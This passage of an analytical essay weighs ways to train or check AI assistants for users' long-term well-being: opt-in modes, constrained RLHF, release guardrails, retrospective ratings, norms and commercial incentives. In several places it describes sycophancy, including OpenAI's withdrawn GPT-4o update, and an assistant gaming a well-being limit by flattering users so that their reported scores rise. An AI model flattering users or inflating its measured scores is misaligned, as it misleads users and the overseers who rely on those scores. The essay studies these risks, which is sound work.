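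Their reply to the charge of paternalism follows the second model. Users would choose whether the assistant carries out their requests, thinks with them or challenges them. They could see what each mode aims for, get a short reason when the assistant disagrees, and overrule it. In the example, the assistant could remind the user that they asked in March for help to stop seeking reassurance, then offer the reassurance if they still wanted it.

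Overruling a user raises a further difficulty when her wishes conflict over time. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. If she can cancel that instruction instantly, it gives her little help, but if she can't, the assistant is enforcing an earlier decision against her present judgement. A delay that Alice set herself, such as an hour before a change takes effect, would respect both wishes better than a target chosen by the developer. The delay shouldn't apply to leaving the service, which China's measures require providers to allow promptly and without trying to prolong the conversation.

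Anderson and colleagues concede that letting users choose doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and menu design still steer people. Many users will never open the settings, so whoever picks the default largely picks the target for them. The same is true of today's assistants, whose users never chose to have them trained on approval. No default is neutral, but developers could ask people to choose a mode before their first personal conversation, with none preselected. Even then, more people would probably pick "supportive friend" than "critical coach", regardless of what the two modes did.

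## Should well-being be the training objective, a limit or only a check?

Developers who measure well-being must still decide how to use the scores. They could train an assistant to raise the scores, train it on user ratings but forbid it to lower the well-being scores, or leave training unchanged and check the scores before each release. Some researchers would rely instead on users' considered judgements, or on standards for what a good assistant does. The user who keeps asking about a partner would get different replies under each plan. Suppose that in week six the partner has just cancelled another dinner, and the user asks again whether the partner is probably just busy.

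### An optional mode

Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term well-being. Users would also choose a role for the assistant. In week six, a concierge offers the reassurance the user asks for. A collaborator thinks the question through with the user, including how much a cancelled dinner can show. A coach points out that the user has asked the same question for six weeks and asks what stops them from raising it with their partner.

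Their main argument is that when developers pick a training objective, they also decide, knowingly or not, when to measure success, whose interests count, and what role the assistant plays. With preference training, success means approval at the end of the turn, only the current user's interests count, and the assistant complies unless a safety rule stops it.

The role a user chooses can conflict with the well-being objective. A concierge trained only on three-month well-being scores might learn to withhold reassurance, and would then no longer fill the role the user chose. Anderson and colleagues propose training on several targets, such as helpfulness, support and truthfulness, and shifting their weights with the chosen role. That seems workable, but well-being would then be only part of the objective for a user who picks the concierge.

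They would also have the assistant watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance. It could then slow down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode.

### Three objections to the proposal

Some people favour preference training as the default because it produces assistants that are broadly useful and rarely confrontational. An assistant trained on well-being might seem intrusive or moralising and drive people away. Anderson and colleagues reply that they want to add an option and keep the default. This addresses the worry but limits the benefit. If 10% of users switch and their well-being rises by an average of 0.1 SD, the average across all users rises by only 0.01 SD, and the people who most want reassurance may be the least likely to choose a mode that withholds it. An optional mode would at least show whether the training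 works before anyone considers making it the default.

Another objection is that long-term measurement is too noisy to train on and too invasive. Anderson and colleagues answer that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which also have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody audits. They ask for opt-in surveys that collect as little as possible. The reply is fairly strong on privacy, since a few voluntary questions reveal less than the conversations a provider may already store. It is weak on noise, because the faults of engagement as a target don't make survey scores precise enough to train on, and collecting little data makes the noise worse. The reply is a much better argument for using the surveys in evaluation than for training on them.

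A third view is that product design is enough. A developer could keep one general-purpose model and add modes, reminders and warnings, which are quicker to change than training. Anderson and colleagues expect that a model trained for approval would keep undermining these features and that commercial pressure would erode them. They cite no experiment that compares the two approaches, but some evidence supports them. After OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, Fortune (2025) quoted an expert who thought that targeted fixes might reduce sycophancy a little, but that removing it would take substantial changes to training. Kirk and colleagues found that instructions alone are fragile too, but their steering vector kept working and required no retraining, so there are options between a written instruction and a new training objective.

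### Keeping preferences, with a limit on harm

A developer can leave ratings as the objective and rule out policies that make people worse off. *Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced this structure for harmful content. It trains a reward model on judgements of which reply is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful, then maximises the reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. With well-being in place of harmful content, the problem becomes

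maximise E[ r(x, y) ]  subject to  E[ S(u, T) | π ] ≥ E[ S(u, T) | π₀ ] − m

Here π₀ is a comparison policy, such as an earlier version of the assistant, and m is the largest average loss in survey scores that the developer will accept. If π₀ is always the previous release, five releases that each lose 0.02 SD will all pass, and users end up 0.10 SD worse off. Keeping π₀ fixed prevents this. Because the limit applies to an average, a developer who worries about serious harm to a few people needs a second limit on the share of users who get much worse.

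Training handles the limit by putting a price on harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the formula, in which c is the cost, d is the limit and λ is the price:

E[ r(x, y) − λ( c(x, y) − d ) ]

The algorithm raises λ when harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below the limit. Suppose users rate comforting replies 8 and frank ones 7, and that comforting people every week lowers their three-month scores by 0.04 SD while frank replies do no harm. Comforting replies get a higher reward as long as 0.04λ is less than 1, so λ will hover around 25. If the limit is 0.01 SD, the assistant can comfort people a quarter of the time. The user with the unreliable partner would get about three comforting replies in twelve weeks, probably in the weeks when comfort pleases them most.

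A limit is attractive because people who disagree about what a good life is can still agree that an assistant shouldn't make its users worse off. A limit also doesn't reward the assistant for pushing scores far above it. But once the limit restricts what the assistant can do, the assistant again has an incentive to inflate reports. If comforting the user every week lowers well-being by 0.04 SD and flattery raises reports by 0.03 SD, the assistant can keep doing both, because the measured loss will be 0.01 SD, just within the limit.

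The existing methods would not help this user much, because they apply the limit to single replies. Few annotators would mark "They're probably just busy" as harmful, so all twelve comforting replies would pass. A limit based on surveys would catch the accumulated effect, but only after months. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model writes. A developer could perhaps use a similar method to tighten a limit when new survey results arrive.

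Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose a limit on each recommendation. Their system ranks places to visit in the usual way but drops any that is too unlikely to be worth the trip, and it recommends nothing if no place qualifies. A second version drops places expected to fall too far short of the best alternative. They tested both versions on simulated travellers, so they could calculate each traveller's enjoyment and travel costs. An assistant giving advice about a user's partner can't make that calculation. If a predictor can't distinguish helpful replies from unhelpful ones, it will give each about a 50% chance of helping, and a rule with an 80% threshold would block every reply.

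### Accepting or rejecting a finished model

Developers can also leave well-being out of training and use it only as a check before release. The developer trains on ratings as usual, gives the new version to a random group of users for three months, and releases it only if their well-being scores don't fall. The trial doesn't change how the version behaves, so the user in the trial still gets comforting replies in week six. If such users end up worse off, the developer withholds the version, and engineers have to work out which of its behaviors caused the decline.

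Companies already run checks of this kind on other measures. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rules. A team names success metrics that a change should improve and guardrail metrics that the change must not worsen by more than a set margin. For example, a team trying to increase music listening might use podcast listening as a guardrail. The company can make some guardrails compulsory and let the team choose the success metrics, so it could require a well-being guardrail for every release.

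The test for a guardrail assumes that the change has done harm equal to the margin unless the data show otherwise. This matters a great deal for noisy measures, because a small survey will nearly always fail to find significant harm, even if there is some. Under the guardrail rule, the developer can't release the change without enough data to rule out harm as large as the margin. With 1,570 users per group and no measured difference, the developer could rule out only losses above about 0.06 SD, the size of the effect of leaving Facebook. For a harmless version to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.02 SD, the trial needs about 31,000 users per group.

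Using several guardrails makes this harder. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five, so each test needs more users. Schultzberg and colleagues show how to correct for this. An average can hide harm to a few people, so before the trial the developer would also have to name any group at special risk, such as users who often ask for reassurance, and then test that group separately.

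*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines a limit with a check. The method trains a model under a deliberately strict limit on harmful replies, then tests it on prompts held back from training. If the upper end of the estimated harm is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can go back to the old one. The method has been tested on three small language models, and its guarantee depends on how accurately the cost model scores the replies.

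A check also needs someone who will act on it. OpenAI let good user ratings outweigh its expert testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It had told those testers to focus on tone and style, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. If the guardrail is compulsory and its margin is fixed in advance, good ratings can't outweigh a bad result.

### Why frequency matters

The more often survey scores change the assistant, the more chances training has to find ways of inflating them.

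| Use of the scores | When they change the assistant | What an inflated score does |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly comparison of finished versions | Once a year | May decide which version stays |
| Release check | At each release | Matters only if the version would otherwise fail |
| Limit during training | At each step while the limit binds | Makes room for replies that earn higher ratings |
| Training objective | At every step | Earns reward directly |

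Suppose a developer compares ten versions of an AI system that are equally good for people but differ by chance in how much they inflate reported well-being, with a standard deviation of 0.02 SD. The highest of the ten inflation values is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so choosing the top scorer adds about 0.03 SD of inflation. Training on the scores added 0.50 SD in the earlier example with ten units of effort.

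The same arithmetic applies to real improvements. If the ten versions differ by 0.02 SD in how much they help people, picking the best one gains only about 0.03 SD. A yearly comparison is therefore safe partly because it achieves little. How strongly the developer should optimize for survey scores depends on how far it trusts the survey, and that trust should come from evidence that past gains in the scores reflected real gains in well-being.

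A check also loses value with repeated use. If a harmful version has a 5% chance of passing, a developer who submits ten of them has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Chittepu and colleagues similarly point out that evaluating candidates repeatedly on the same data leads to overconfidence about the final test.

### Asking users to look back

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues proposed showing users a summary of their past month and leaving the judgement to them. For example, the assistant might show that a user has asked the same question six times, and ask whether that was a good use of the assistant. Comforting replies would get a lower reward in the next round of training if the user says no, and a higher reward if the user says those were bad weeks and the comfort helped.

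Asking users to look back on a month of conversations respects their authority more than a life-satisfaction target does. Their answers are also easier to measure, because promotions and illnesses affect people's opinions of the conversations much less than their opinions of their lives. A trial needs only about 175 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 SD between two versions of the assistant. But users can't see how the month would have gone with other replies, and those who adopted a false belief with the assistant's help may look back fondly on the conversations.

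In a more demanding version from philosophy, the target is what people would want if they were better informed and had thought it through. Zhi‑Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept this as a partial solution. It works when preferences change because people learn something, such as that the partner has been seeing someone else, but gives no answer when their values change. After a year, the user may have come to prefer a distant relationship, through reflection or just by getting used to one. Neither preference is necessarily better informed, so more information can't show which one the assistant should serve.

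### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi‑Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow norms that fit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. They argue that current practice is already close to this, because annotators who compare two replies usually report which is more helpful or truthful by the guidelines they were given, not which they would want for themselves. Their ratings are therefore already evidence about a standard.

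In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a good assistant admits that it is unsure what the person wants and doesn't try to optimise their life. When a choice is hard, it helps them make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It puts their values ahead of their immediate requests. In week six, such an assistant might say that it can't know why the partner cancelled. If the user had said that honesty matters most to them in a relationship, it might ask whether they have told the partner honestly how this feels. It would not steer them towards staying or leaving, even if one reliably produced higher scores.

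Using norms avoids reducing a life to one number, and a grader can apply them to a single reply. But, as with rubrics, only outcome data would show whether users did any better. Doctors have professional norms as well as clinical trials, and the trials sometimes show that accepted practice harms patients. Norms and a well-being check are therefore compatible, since graders can use norms to judge individual replies and the check can help show whether following those norms benefits users.

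### Aims that users write themselves

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems should actively support flourishing and that avoiding harm is only a minimum. The group includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, who write in their own names. They say that flourishing "cannot be collapsed into a single reward signal", because its parts trade off differently across cultures and stages of life, so users and communities should set the aims. They distinguish consented guidance, where someone authorises a system to help them live up to their own goals, from technocratic imposition, where others define those goals.

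Under this plan, the week-six reply depends on what the user wrote earlier. If they had asked for help becoming less anxious, the assistant would help them tolerate the uncertainty. If they wanted to be married within two years, it would say that six weeks of cancelled plans are worth discussing soon. For someone from a community where families help choose partners, it might suggest talking to an aunt.

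To make this possible, Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a market of add-ons that shape a general model, such as a homeschooling package that a parent buys from an educational charity. Independent auditors would test whether each add-on upholds its stated values. The researchers also suggest early signs of benefit, such as whether people learn to do a task without help. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial. If buyers choose the add-on they enjoy most, the market brings back the original problem. They would need outcome data to know which add-on helps, so the plan depends on measured well-being more than its language suggests.

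*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes training an assistant to help people reach situations where they have many choices, which is another way to avoid defining the good life. In practice, its assistant writes the predictable parts of code and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. It is hard to identify an equivalent predictable part in a conversation about someone's romantic partner.

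### When one person gains and another loses

Any well-being measure also needs a rule about people other than the user. Suppose a frank conversation leads the user to end the relationship, which raises the user's life satisfaction by 1 point and lowers the partner's by 2. An assistant trained on the sum of everyone's scores would try to talk users like this one into staying with partners they want to leave. An assistant trained only on the user's score would avoid this, but it would also approve of leaving a sister to care for an ill parent, as in the earlier example.

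The two cases have identical scores, so no weighting can separate them. They differ because the sister can fairly expect help with their parent, while nobody is owed a romantic relationship. This is a good reason to handle conflicts with norms instead of a larger sum. Anderson and colleagues would limit harm to others and also check which groups of users the assistant agrees with and which it challenges. Zhi‑Xuan and colleagues say a good assistant may try to dissuade someone who wishes another person harm out of anger, and may refuse to harm others directly.

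Users of a recommender system can harm one another indirectly. Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, model content providers that need a certain amount of engagement to continue. Imagine ten readers who slightly prefer a national news site, and two who depend on a local one that needs five readers to survive. If the system gives everyone their favourite, the local site closes and two people lose something they value. Always matching each user to the best provider performs poorly in the paper's model for this sort of reason. Sending three of the ten to the local site would keep it open, but those three would get a slightly worse service for the benefit of strangers, and an assistant that promised to serve their well-being would have to tell them so.

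### Would a company that earns from usage agree?

Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based prices and retention targets reward continued use even when people would be better off using a product less. Reporting on OpenAI in 2025 supports this. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the company as under enormous pressure to justify its valuation. According to The Decoder's summaries of the investigation, daily and weekly return rates became ChatGPT's main measures of success, and in October 2025 the company reportedly aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by year's end. A version of ChatGPT that led people to phone a friend instead of using it would have worked against that goal. Zhi‑Xuan and colleagues add that even developers with a social mission face market incentives, because they need to raise capital.

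Two models suggest that the conflict between well-being and engagement may be smaller than it looks. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a recommender that takes users' benefit into account gets close to the best possible result for them while losing very little engagement. But the model is deliberately simple and leaves out users who tire of content or whose preferences conflict over time, and much of the concern is about these users. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2022) shows that well-timed breaks can sustain long-term engagement by preventing burn-out. The system still maximises engagement, so its objective does not reward helping someone who would be better off leaving for good.

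A company that charges a flat fee can afford a drop in use, but not many more cancellations. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages that cost the company a cent each, for a profit of $14. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, they stay for 20 months on average and yield $280 in profit each. A franker version of the assistant cuts messages to 400 and raises the monthly profit to $16. If cancellations don't change, the total rises to $320. If they rise to 6%, the average stay falls to 16.7 months and the total to $267. A company that sells advertising or charges per message earns less as soon as use falls.

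An optional well-being mode is the easiest approach for a company to accept if its revenue depends on the default mode, but it could also become a marketing label. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for and how they evaluate it. A release check doesn't reduce revenue until it blocks a profitable version, and then a company that sets its own margin will be tempted to widen it. An outside body could set the margin and run the survey, but no company has an obvious commercial reason to invite one.
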